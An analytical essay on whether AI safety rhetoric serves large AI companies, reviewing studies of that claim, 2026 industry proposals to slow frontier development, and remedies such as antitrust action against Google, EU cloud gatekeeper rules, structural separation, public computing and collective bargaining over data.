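Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests, joint conferences and combined methods. A test might require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. Safety researchers' techniques for examining the inside of a model could help ethics researchers audit it for bias, and ethics researchers know how to involve affected people in deciding what a model should do. These proposals could improve individual models, but they don't address who owns the models.

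Stead and Hobbs come closer to the critics' concerns. They define extreme concentration as a small group using AI to disempower most people in a way that nobody can effectively challenge or reverse. They list unequal access to hardware as one possible cause, and cite market shares for chips and computing much like those the critics use. Such shares alone don't meet the definition, but they help identify companies that might one day be able to dictate terms to a government.

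Public computing may offer the most common ground. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends public AI infrastructure so that governments and citizens don't depend entirely on companies, but warns that too much central control can create a single point of failure. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whoever controls compute also decides what developers build and evaluate. The European Union has begun to open publicly owned supercomputers to AI developers, and a US task force has proposed a national research resource, but neither scheme comes close to letting its users govern it. If users helped decide who gets computing time, the schemes could reduce dependence on companies without giving officials sole control.

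## Whether talk of AI safety serves the large companies

Many safety researchers want governments to restrain AI companies, but critics often argue that talk of catastrophe helps those companies. The critics are suspicious partly because AI executives have given such warnings themselves. In May 2023 the heads of several AI companies and leading scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the companies went on building AI. In this debate, an existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction.

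Critics tend to make four claims at once, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms | Concern, money or lawmaking moves away from present harms | Attention to both kinds of risk rises together |
| Warnings advertise how powerful the product is | Investors or customers pay more after a warning | Warnings put buyers off |
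| Safety talk makes the companies the authorities on risk | Officials adopt the companies' definitions and advice | Governments set standards that the companies opposed |
| Safety talk leads to rules that only large companies can meet | Small rivals give up because of the rules | The rules fall mainly on large companies, which resist them |

None of these claims depends on anyone lying, since a chief executive can sincerely fear a technology and still profit from saying so. The warnings could also be true even if they benefit the companies.

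### Five decoys

Vertesi and colleagues make the broadest version of the charge. They draw on the sociologist Manuel Castells, who studied Rupert Murdoch's media empire and thought that the greatest power in such an empire belonged to the people who set a network's goals and connect it to other networks, such as finance and politics. Vertesi and colleagues see the same power in AI, where a small group of executives and investors decide how the industry grows by trading chips, data-centre space and shares with one another.

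They use "decoy" for a debate that keeps people's attention on AI products while this group assembles its network. They describe five:

| Decoy | The debate | What it hides, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | What AI really is and can do | How the vague label "AI" attracts grants and investment |
| Inevitability | When human-level AI will arrive and which country will get there first | That people are choosing who pays for the data centres and who owns them |
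| Disruption | How many jobs AI will replace | Ordinary corporate restructuring and the movement of work abroad |
| Safety | Whether the systems are safe | Who profits from building them |
| Regulatory | Which rules AI products should follow | How established companies help to write the rules |

Vertesi and colleagues object to how companies use the word "safety" differently with different audiences, not to safety itself. Companies use it with investors to distinguish their products from other developers', and with the public to suggest that somebody responsible is in charge. Meanwhile, the job of reducing the risk of extinction falls largely to the people who will suffer least from AI's other effects.

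Vertesi and colleagues' main example on regulation is Sam Altman of OpenAI. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license AI developers. They compare this to the railway magnates, who found that laws they had helped to write protected them from newcomers. After Donald Trump returned to office, Altman went along with an order to remove barriers to AI development.

Altman's change of position is good evidence that his support for regulation depended on who was in power. It is weaker evidence that licensing would have benefited OpenAI, because a company that expected to gain much from licences might have kept asking for them.

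A bigger problem is that the theory can explain almost anything. Under it, a company that resists regulation is defending its power, and one that asks for regulation is using a decoy. People who criticise a biased chatbot also strengthen the industry, whatever they intend, because they keep attention on the product. Vertesi and colleagues say that open models and newcomers such as DeepSeek may disrupt the network, but that the established companies can also absorb such challenges. Since the theory fits both outcomes, neither would be evidence for it.

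A narrower version of the theory could be tested. Vertesi and colleagues think that the European Union's AI Act, which regulates the technology and often lets companies assess their own risks, entrenches the leading companies. They prefer the Digital Markets Act because it regulates how gatekeepers treat everyone else. If they are right, the largest companies should keep their market shares and profit margins under the AI Act and lose some of both where the Digital Markets Act applies. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't attempt this comparison.

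### Who gets to define safety

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) tested part of the claim about authority by studying how companies write about safety. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "responsibility", and collected 75 documents by July 2025. Of these, 38 were updates on policies and safety measures, 28 were opinion pieces, and 9 were help or research pages. De, Lima and Zou then studied the documents using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language makes some people's authority seem natural.

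They found that the companies spread responsibility across developers, users, governments and civil society but seldom made clear who would be accountable for actual harm. Google recommended that governments be cautious about changing liability law. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". OpenAI argued that it had to build the most advanced AI to guide AI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This is the clearest example of a company claiming authority, because OpenAI treats owning the technology as a qualification for judging it.

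Some of the documents fit the critics' account less well. Google wrote that leaving the most contentious uses of AI to companies would be undemocratic. De and colleagues interpret this as a way for Google to keep its authority over all other uses. They may be right, but they would presumably have drawn a similar conclusion if Google had rejected outside rules altogether. The documents also discuss bias and misinformation as well as weapons and loss of control, so the companies weren't talking only about distant catastrophes.

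De and colleagues searched for "responsibility" and "accountability", so it isn't surprising that both became main themes. They didn't compare these companies with firms in other industries, such as drug companies or airlines, which may praise their own safety committees in much the same way. They also didn't test whether readers believed the documents. The study is therefore good evidence that the companies present themselves as authorities on risk, but not that officials accept them as such.

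In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues looked beyond the companies to explain how the field of AI safety gained its authority. According to De and colleagues' summary, they attributed it to a network of institutes, grants, student groups, competitions and career schemes. Ahmed and colleagues warned that this could produce a monoculture in which researchers share the same assumptions and neglect other risks. To show that AI companies control the field, a study would have to separate company funding from charitable donations and compare what each funded.

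Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, also writing in 2024, trace the field's ideas to seven overlapping movements they call TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, which seeks to improve human bodies and minds through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future. They connect the movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they inspired the effort to build human-level AI. Vertesi and colleagues add that people with these ideas often see human-level AI as both inevitable and a threat to humanity, and so conclude that someone must make it safe.

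This may explain why some founders and donors chose AI, but where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is true. The label also covers people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers on extinction from AI, wants the companies to stop building more advanced systems. It is hard to see how the companies would profit if governments made them stop.

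### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the premises of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. According to this argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each supposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

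Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of AI. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have also long had influence, and they usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and other present problems and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

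Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. Their objection about causes is convincing, but much of their evidence on lawmaking consists of a few examples, and one governor's decisions don't show how legislators in general spend their time. They also concede that there may be trade-offs. Cleaning a training dataset to reduce bias, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of the researchers, Uuk, has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

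Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect public opinion in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

| Experiment | Participants |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
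| May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short introduction. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated risks and benefits of AI.

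The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower ratings of its ability to cause present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

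In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third, larger experiment found no drop, so the earlier result may have been due to chance.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. They can't show what years of such headlines would do. They also provide little evidence about lobbying or funding, because participants can rate two risks highly without having to choose between them. Suppose a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on AI and, after meeting company representatives, moves six of them from data workers' pay to biological weapons. The committee would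 have been distracted even if the public were as worried about pay as before. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Committee calendars, research budgets and records of meetings with officials would provide better evidence on institutions. Silva and Oduro's finding that conference papers on safety overtook those on ethics in 2025 is a start. But safety research could have grown without taking money or people from ethics, so a study would have to follow the same funders and researchers over time.

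### Warnings as advertising

Hoes and Gilardi's results are also relevant to the claim that warnings about AI work as advertising. The existential headlines made AI seem more powerful, at least in its capacity for harm. But the experiments didn't measure whether people became more willing to buy AI products or invest in developers, and frightened people may be less willing to do either.

Anthropic is a useful test case because it warns about AI more than most companies and has grown very quickly. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was calling for slower development while preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that its warnings and support for regulation have brought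 accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

Anthropic's customers may simply like its models, so the company's success doesn't show that warnings about AI risk help sell its products. Now that its shares trade publicly, researchers could check whether the share price tends to rise after a warning. They would need to study many warnings to separate the effect from that of other news.

### Rules and who can afford them

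The claim that regulation favors large companies has a sound economic basis. If every developer had to spend $30 million a year on risk assessments and outside testing, Anthropic would spend 0.04 percent of its revenue, which is about $68 billion a year at its latest quarterly pace. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 30 percent. Karpf adds that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so its rivals would have more to change.

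Lawmakers can avoid much of this effect by exempting small companies. According to Lawfare, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, tie their requirements to annual revenue of at least $500 million. In the example, a company at that threshold would spend 6 percent of its revenue on compliance, and the start-up would spend nothing. Start-ups say such exemptions do not spare them completely. A large customer might, for instance, ask every supplier to pass the same tests.

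Some of Anthropic's opponents in business and government make the critics' argument too. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that mandatory testing would make developers queue for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. He accused Amodei of thinking AI "too powerful to distribute" and said it was "too powerful to centralize". An opinion article in Fortune (2026) replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a restaurant costs far less to start than a company that trains large models. A three-month queue could also hurt a start-up with six months of cash much more than it would hurt Anthropic.

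If safety rules protected the largest companies, those companies should generally have supported them, but their record is mixed. OpenAI publicly opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed, while Anthropic decided after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June 2023, a month after Altman's appearance in the Senate, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had earlier urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. This suggests that OpenAI welcomed regulation in general but resisted a particular rule that would have applied to it.

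That pattern supports the critics' suspicion of the companies' motives, but not the claim that safety rules favour large companies, because OpenAI seems to have expected the European rule to be a burden. Public statements are incomplete evidence, since companies can also lobby in private or through trade associations. Draft amendments and records of meetings would be much more reliable evidence of what each company wanted.

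### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's statement wasn't "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei probably wanted to keep going at full speed.

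The following month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a coordinated slowdown, but they didn't ask for one to begin. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

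Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed it the same day, arguing that predictions of doom and centralised regulation were themselves more dangerous. Some scholars and people in the industry suspected that leading companies had begun to fall behind and wanted regulation to change the rules. Meta's disagreement with OpenAI and Anthropic makes it hard to treat safety talk as a strategy shared by all of Big Tech. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disagreed with each other days earlier, over the Open Weights letter.

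The statement is weak evidence of the companies' sincerity, because endorsing it required them to give up almost nothing. A company that feared a race would ask the government to restrain everyone, but so would one that only wanted to look responsible. Steps a company takes alone are better evidence, because its rivals can take advantage of them.

Anthropic announced steps to slow its AI development on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build and govern it. He rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but thinks the companies must slow down enough to proceed safely. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training,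 by at least six weeks. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic mainly wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The commercial cost is hard to estimate. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter, so a later launch that cut its sales by 5 percent for six weeks would cost it about $390 million. But Anthropic was short of computing capacity, and if it could use the idle chips to serve customers, the delay might cost it much less.

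The benefit to safety may be small. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would do more, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants a pause. Its criticism shows that many people who fear catastrophe don't consider the companies' proposals adequate.

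Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Whether this would protect Anthropic's lead depends on who has to wait. If every developer must wait equally long after each new model, a company that is three months ahead will probably stay ahead. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, a follower can use its own model immediately and catch up. Amodei's wording is closer to the second version, which would slow the leader most.

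OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as confidence in them grows. Altman and Brockman reason that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

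This commitment could eventually cost OpenAI a lot of money, but it costs little until a limit stops the company from training or releasing a model. Altman and Brockman also write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, yet they want the leading developers to agree on limits. A critic could reasonably compare this to competitors agreeing among themselves how good their products may be. The comparison would be much weaker if a public authority set the limits and smaller developers had a say in them.

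Karpf wrote before either November proposal, but his main objection still applies to voluntary measures. Like SE Gyges, he rejects the comparison with bank examiners, who have legal authority. He expects evaluators at AI companies who lack that authority to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees they work beside may also start applying for those employees' jobs.

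Amodei's proposed law partly answers this objection. It would require companies to admit evaluators, and it would let the government block a dangerous model's release, training or internal use. He also thinks federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. These powers would reduce Anthropic's authority over its own models, which is not what the critics' account predicts. Karpf, however, expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. The company's behaviour once Congress has a bill to amend will be a good test of that prediction, especially if the bill would let officials block one of Anthropic's own models.

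## Proposed remedies and their weaknesses

Most of the critics' remedies aim to change who owns the chips, cloud platforms and data, or the terms on which everyone else gets access to them. Laws that make companies test their models don't change that ownership. The critics disagree about whether public bodies should build their own AI, and a few would rather stop large-scale AI than share it.

### The Google cases

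Competition law acts mainly on lock-in and on a company's hold over its customers, and it can work slowly. The US government sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine on their devices.

Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini app, so a phone maker that installs Gemini can also install ChatGPT. Google also has to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on how people use search. But it kept Chrome, and it can still pay to be the default. Mehta was cautious partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google and had much more money than its earlier rivals.

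The states that sued alongside the federal government want to ban Google's payments for default placement. Without a ban, they argue in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". They have a point, since Google can outbid almost any chatbot start-up for the place people see first. But a ban would also hurt companies that depend on the payments, such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

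MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that enforcers asked an appeals court in July to stop Google from sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that Google has also appealed, and that both sides wanted the court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December 2026. The two sides are also still arguing in the lower court about what the existing order requires.

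In a separate case, a court in Virginia refused to break up Google's advertising technology business but ordered the company to integrate its products closely with those of its rivals, which the Department of Justice (2026) called substantial relief. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts this as the American agencies' third failure in three attempts to break up a large technology company. The FTC had earlier failed to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come, but critics so far have little reason to expect a court to break up a company that builds AI.

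### Europe's rules for the two largest clouds

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets gatekeepers' duties in advance, so regulators don't have to prove a new abuse each time. The decision to apply it to Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure followed more than a year of investigation and gives the companies six months to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*.

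Kirkwood explains that two of the duties fit cloud computing fairly well. A gatekeeper must not make it harder for users to switch between the software services they reach through its platform. This could let the company behind the hotel chatbot combine Azure's chips with another provider's database. A gatekeeper must also let users move their data out continuously and in real time. The maximum fine is 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales.

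Few of the law's other duties were written for cloud services. Portable data would also solve only part of the problem. In the earlier hypothetical example, the chatbot company paid $4,500 to transfer its data but $96,000 for engineers to rewrite its software. The law would help much more if regulators used it to make the clouds' databases and tools work alike, but a provider could reasonably object that it would then have less reason to develop better databases and tools.

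Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft criticised regulators for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. Microsoft is defending its own interests, but Google Cloud's sales did double in a year. A third investigation is still examining whether the Digital Markets Act suits cloud computing.

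Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission ordered Google to share search data with competitors. Google appealed in September 2026, saying that the order would expose people's private search histories "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The objection serves Google's interests, but the privacy problem is real because a rare search can identify the person who made it. Rare searches are also the hardest for a small rival to collect for itself.

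### Separating clouds from models

Structural separation would go further by forbidding one company to own both a cloud business and a model developer. This would address vertical integration, because a cloud company with no model of its own would have less reason to favour one developer over another. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, made a general case for such rules in a 2019 article on platforms.

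In 1906 Congress tried to separate American railways from the businesses that shipped goods on them. It forbade railways to carry most goods they had produced themselves, since a railway that owned coal mines could charge rival mines more. Three years later the Supreme Court decided that a railway could still carry coal from a separate mining company in which it owned shares. Cloud companies that invest in AI developers are in a similar position, and the FTC found that their contracts can also restrict what a developer releases.

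No authority has forced a large cloud provider to split off its AI model business. In November 2024 the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department dropped the request in March 2025, after Anthropic objected that a sale would harm it.

Economists mainly object that separation can raise prices. Marciniak, who favours stronger competition enforcement, accepts that integration can lower the costs of doing business and make services work better together. For instance, Google can design a chip for the model that will run on it.

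Prices can rise even if no such savings are lost. Suppose computing for an AI service costs $20 a year per customer and the developer has no other costs. The service would have 100,000 customers if it were free, and it loses 1,000 of them for every dollar it charges per year. Each company sets the price that earns it the most profit.

| Who supplies the service | Cloud's charge | Customer's price | Customers |
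|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns the only cloud and the only model | None | $60 | 40,000 |
| One cloud and one separate developer | $60 | $80 | 20,000 |
| One cloud and many developers | $60 | $60 | 40,000 |
| Many clouds and one developer | $20 | $60 | 40,000 |
| Many clouds and many developers | $20 | $20 | 80,000 |

Splitting a monopoly into two monopolies, one supplying the other, makes customers worse off because each adds its own profit margin. Separation lowers prices only when both layers become competitive. Many AI developers compete today, but three companies dominate the cloud, so separating cloud companies from AI developers would by itself do little to lower prices.

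The first and third rows have the same price, so an economist who looks only at prices has no reason to prefer either. A critic would prefer the third because it lets many developers decide what to build. The critics' best reply to the economists is therefore that separation protects choice and independence, and that other measures must lower cloud prices.

Separation could also backfire. Anthropic is developing its own infrastructure to reduce its reliance on expensive rentals, and a simple ban on owning both computing infrastructure and AI models would force it to keep renting. Lawmakers could exempt companies that don't rent computing to others, but Anthropic already ranks among the ten largest cloud providers. A milder rule would let companies own both if they offered every developer the same terms, but regulators would then have to check thousands of confidential contracts.

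Verdegem doubts break-ups for another reason: social media platforms are useful because they connect everyone. This is a good argument against splitting Facebook into five networks, but a weak one against separating Google's cloud from Gemini, since neither depends on connecting its users to one another.

### Public computing on private chips

Governments can also pay for computing themselves, to ease the scarcity that lets cloud companies charge rent. The European Union plans several "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI. Groups of companies and public bodies would build them together. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in November 2026 that there would be seven, at a cost of about €30 billion. But Amazon alone planned to spend several times as much on capital investment that year.

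Rahman reports that private companies invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, compared with $5.3 billion of public spending. A public programme can't match the companies everywhere, so it has to choose what to use its computing for. Giving universities enough computing to check the companies' claims would cost far less than training a rival to Claude.

The three questions that Hawkins and colleagues ask about territory, ownership and chips offer a way to judge whether the gigafactories reduce dependence. The data centres would stand in Europe, and European organisations could own them, but the chips would probably come from Nvidia. Public money could therefore reduce Europe's dependence on foreign data centre owners without reducing its dependence on its main chip supplier. If chips took 60 percent of the budget, Europe would spend €18 billion on them, and it would have to spend heavily again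 when they became outdated, perhaps after five years.

A public data centre would still help a university or start-up that can't get computing on reasonable terms. It can publish its prices and run without favouring its own model, and an American cloud company couldn't withdraw the service. But the US government could still restrict exports of the next generation of chips.

Paying for researchers to use commercial clouds is quicker, but it reduces dependence least. In 2021 Whittaker objected that American plans for a national research cloud would send public money to the same technology companies. When such a subsidy ends, the researchers are left with software written for Amazon's tools and no computers, whereas a public data centre that loses its funding still leaves the government with the building, the electricity connection and some experienced staff.

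Companies often say that public investment stifles innovation. Verdegem answers by citing Mazzucato, who found that governments funded the technologies behind the iPhone's satellite navigation, touch screen and voice assistant, and that a US science agency funded Google's search algorithm. These findings are good evidence that public money can produce important inventions, but they also support Rikap's warning, because Apple and Google ended up with most of the profit. Governments that want a different result would have to attach conditions to the money, such as public ownership of what it pays for.

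### Commons and public services

Verdegem proposes to hold AI's main inputs as a commons, a resource that a community shares and manages together. He draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can look after shared resources without either selling them off or handing them to the state. The proposal acts on three of the companies' advantages at once:

- Data trusts would decide who may use people's data and for what. Hotel guests, for example, could join a trust that let a university study their conversations but refused an insurer.
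- Governments would pool money for shared computing.
- Universities would get enough funding to keep their AI researchers, and public bodies enough to employ their own technical staff instead of hiring contractors.

Verdegem's proposed commons would cover more than data, which partly answers Srnicek's objection that open data would end up on Amazon's servers. Verdegem says much less about who would settle disputes within the commons. Patients, hospitals and drug companies may want different things from the same medical records, and a vote among them could go against the patients.

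Rahman proposes treating AI in services such as health care, courts and water supply as a public utility. A tax on platform and cloud companies would finance a trust fund, and federal and state regulators would oversee the systems alongside local boards that include the people affected. American law already requires some utilities to serve everybody on fair terms. The main example of a public alternative is the city-owned internet network in Chattanooga, Tennessee, which offers very fast connections and uses its surplus to give poorer residents free access. More than 900 American communities have public broadband.

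Broadband is an encouraging comparison, but it is an easier case because a city can use the same fibre cables for decades, while an AI service needs new chips and models every few years. Rahman admits that co-operative clouds can't yet supply enough computing to train large models, and that public funding may not outlast the government that approved it. The second Trump administration, for instance, ended a programme to widen internet access. Rahman also thinks that even if "a series of political miracles" allowed Amazon to be nationalised, this wouldn't meet the needs of poorer countries.

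Small projects can produce capable models by building on those of large companies. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington used about $50 of cloud credits to train S1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on some tests. They started from one of Alibaba's free Qwen models and taught it to imitate the reasoning of Google's Gemini. Rahman concludes that alternatives can be cheap but not fully independent. The $50 covered only the last step of a process on which Alibaba and Google had already spent far more.

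Switzerland's Apertus is more independent. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released its parameters, training data and methods in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages, including Romansh. Its developers excluded text from websites that had since refused AI crawlers, even when they had older copies, so they gave up one of the advantages of collecting data early.

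Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ in all. At the speed and price that Sastry and colleagues assume for an H100, the computing would take 5.9 million chip-hours and cost about $33 million. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. The estimate excludes salaries, failed experiments and the risk of buying a supercomputer that stands idle.

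Apertus runs on a Swiss supercomputer, but that supercomputer uses Nvidia chips. The telecom company Swisscom offers the model to businesses, and anyone can download it, so nobody has a complete count of its users. When Apertus was released, it was closer to Meta's models from the previous year than to the best commercial ones. That may be good enough for translating official letters or researching how training works, but a business that wants the most capable coding agent would still go to Anthropic or OpenAI.

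### Bargaining over data

Vincent and colleagues propose collective bargaining for journalists, researchers and other producers of information, who have little bargaining power when they deal with AI companies alone. Organisations representing them could demand payment, reports on how companies use the data, or a ban on certain uses.

Vincent and colleagues disagree with the usual case for open data. Anyone may use public information, but the companies with the most money and computing power can get the most out of it, so publishing everything may increase their power. The same objection applies to any commons that admits large companies on the same terms as everyone else. They propose an arrangement between secrecy and publication, in which a trusted organisation holds the information and decides who gets it.

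Keeping the producers together is difficult. Suppose 1,000 publishers of travel guides ask a developer for $60 million a year, or $60,000 each, and the developer needs only 600 of them to train a good model. It can offer 600 publishers $70,000 each, for a total of $42 million, and pay the other 400 nothing. Once publishers realise this, each has a reason to sign early, even for much less than $60,000.

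The organisation can prevent such side deals if its members give it the sole right to license their work, but competition authorities may regard that as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore consider the legal problem the most basic one and ask regulators to state that such joint bargaining is lawful. They acknowledge that joint bargaining could go too far and produce cartels that harm the market.

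American songwriters have bargained together through ASCAP, a licensing society, since 1914. ASCAP accepted a settlement in 1941 after the government sued it. The present version lets a court set ASCAP's prices and leaves members free to license songs themselves. Producers of data could probably get a similar compromise, but if members could still make side deals, the travel publishers would have the same problem. A developer can also usually replace one guide to Lisbon with another, while radio stations need particular songs that listeners know.

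Even successful bargaining could strengthen the largest AI companies, because they can afford payments that a start-up can't. Vincent and colleagues propose that the organisations might give their data freely to everyone except market leaders. This would answer the objection if the leaders couldn't get the data through a smaller company or copy its model's answers.

### Whether to build or refuse

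Verdegem and Rahman want to change who owns AI, and both assume that some of it is worth having. Other critics object to large-scale AI itself. In *Resisting AI* (2022), the British scholar Dan McQuillan argues that AI's harms come from the way it sorts people and from the institutions that use it, so a public owner would reproduce many of them.

*Inhuman Power* (2019), by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, has influenced both sides. Rahman cites its argument that AI is the ultimate instrument of capital and could make people obsolete. Verdegem takes up its idea of AI as a communal utility, with workers and communities deciding which tasks machines should do. They could also decide that machines should do none, so democratic control could lead to refusal.

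Some refusals have worked on a limited scale. After a strike in 2023, American film and television writers won a contract under which studios can't make them use AI. Communities can also try to limit the supply of computing by opposing data centres. Marciniak describes how a Chilean court required the assessment of a data centre planned for Santiago, in a region already short of water, to include the effects of climate change. Ireland's energy regulator has set new conditions for connecting data centres to the electricity network.

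Opponents of a data centre mainly influence where it is built. Marciniak points out that large companies can choose among countries, so a project that one town refuses may go to a poorer town with less power to refuse. Writers had more bargaining power because studios couldn't easily replace their skills. Their union will lose some of that power if models become good enough to replace its members.

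The choice between building and refusing depends on which harm matters most. A public cloud could charge the chatbot company less rent, but public ownership of the chips would not help the receptionists who lost their jobs to the chatbot. A public data centre in Santiago would need as much water as a private one of the same design.

### Whether sharing AI would spread danger

Safety researchers object that wider access to advanced AI would also help people who want to make weapons. This objection applies to some remedies more than others. Paying travel publishers or banning exclusive contracts for Gemini would not give anyone new capabilities. Large public data centres might, if they let more organisations train advanced models, although their managers could check who was using the centres and for what.

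Vincent and colleagues argue that concentration is itself a danger, because they expect those most willing to set safety aside to win a race to control most of the world's capital. This is plausible, but a careful company could also win such a race by being better at its work. Vincent and colleagues also want independent organisations to withhold some information from AI companies, because evaluators need test material that a model hasn't already seen. This argument is easier to support, since a test is a poor measure once a model has trained on the answers.

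The objection is hardest to answer if a public alternative succeeds. Apertus can be free to download partly because it is well behind the most capable models. A downloadable public model that matched them could help a university check Anthropic's claims, but it could also help a criminal. Its owners could instead keep the parameters private and offer the model only as a service, with checks on its users. They would then decide who may use advanced AI and for what, a power the critics object to when Anthropic or OpenAI has it.
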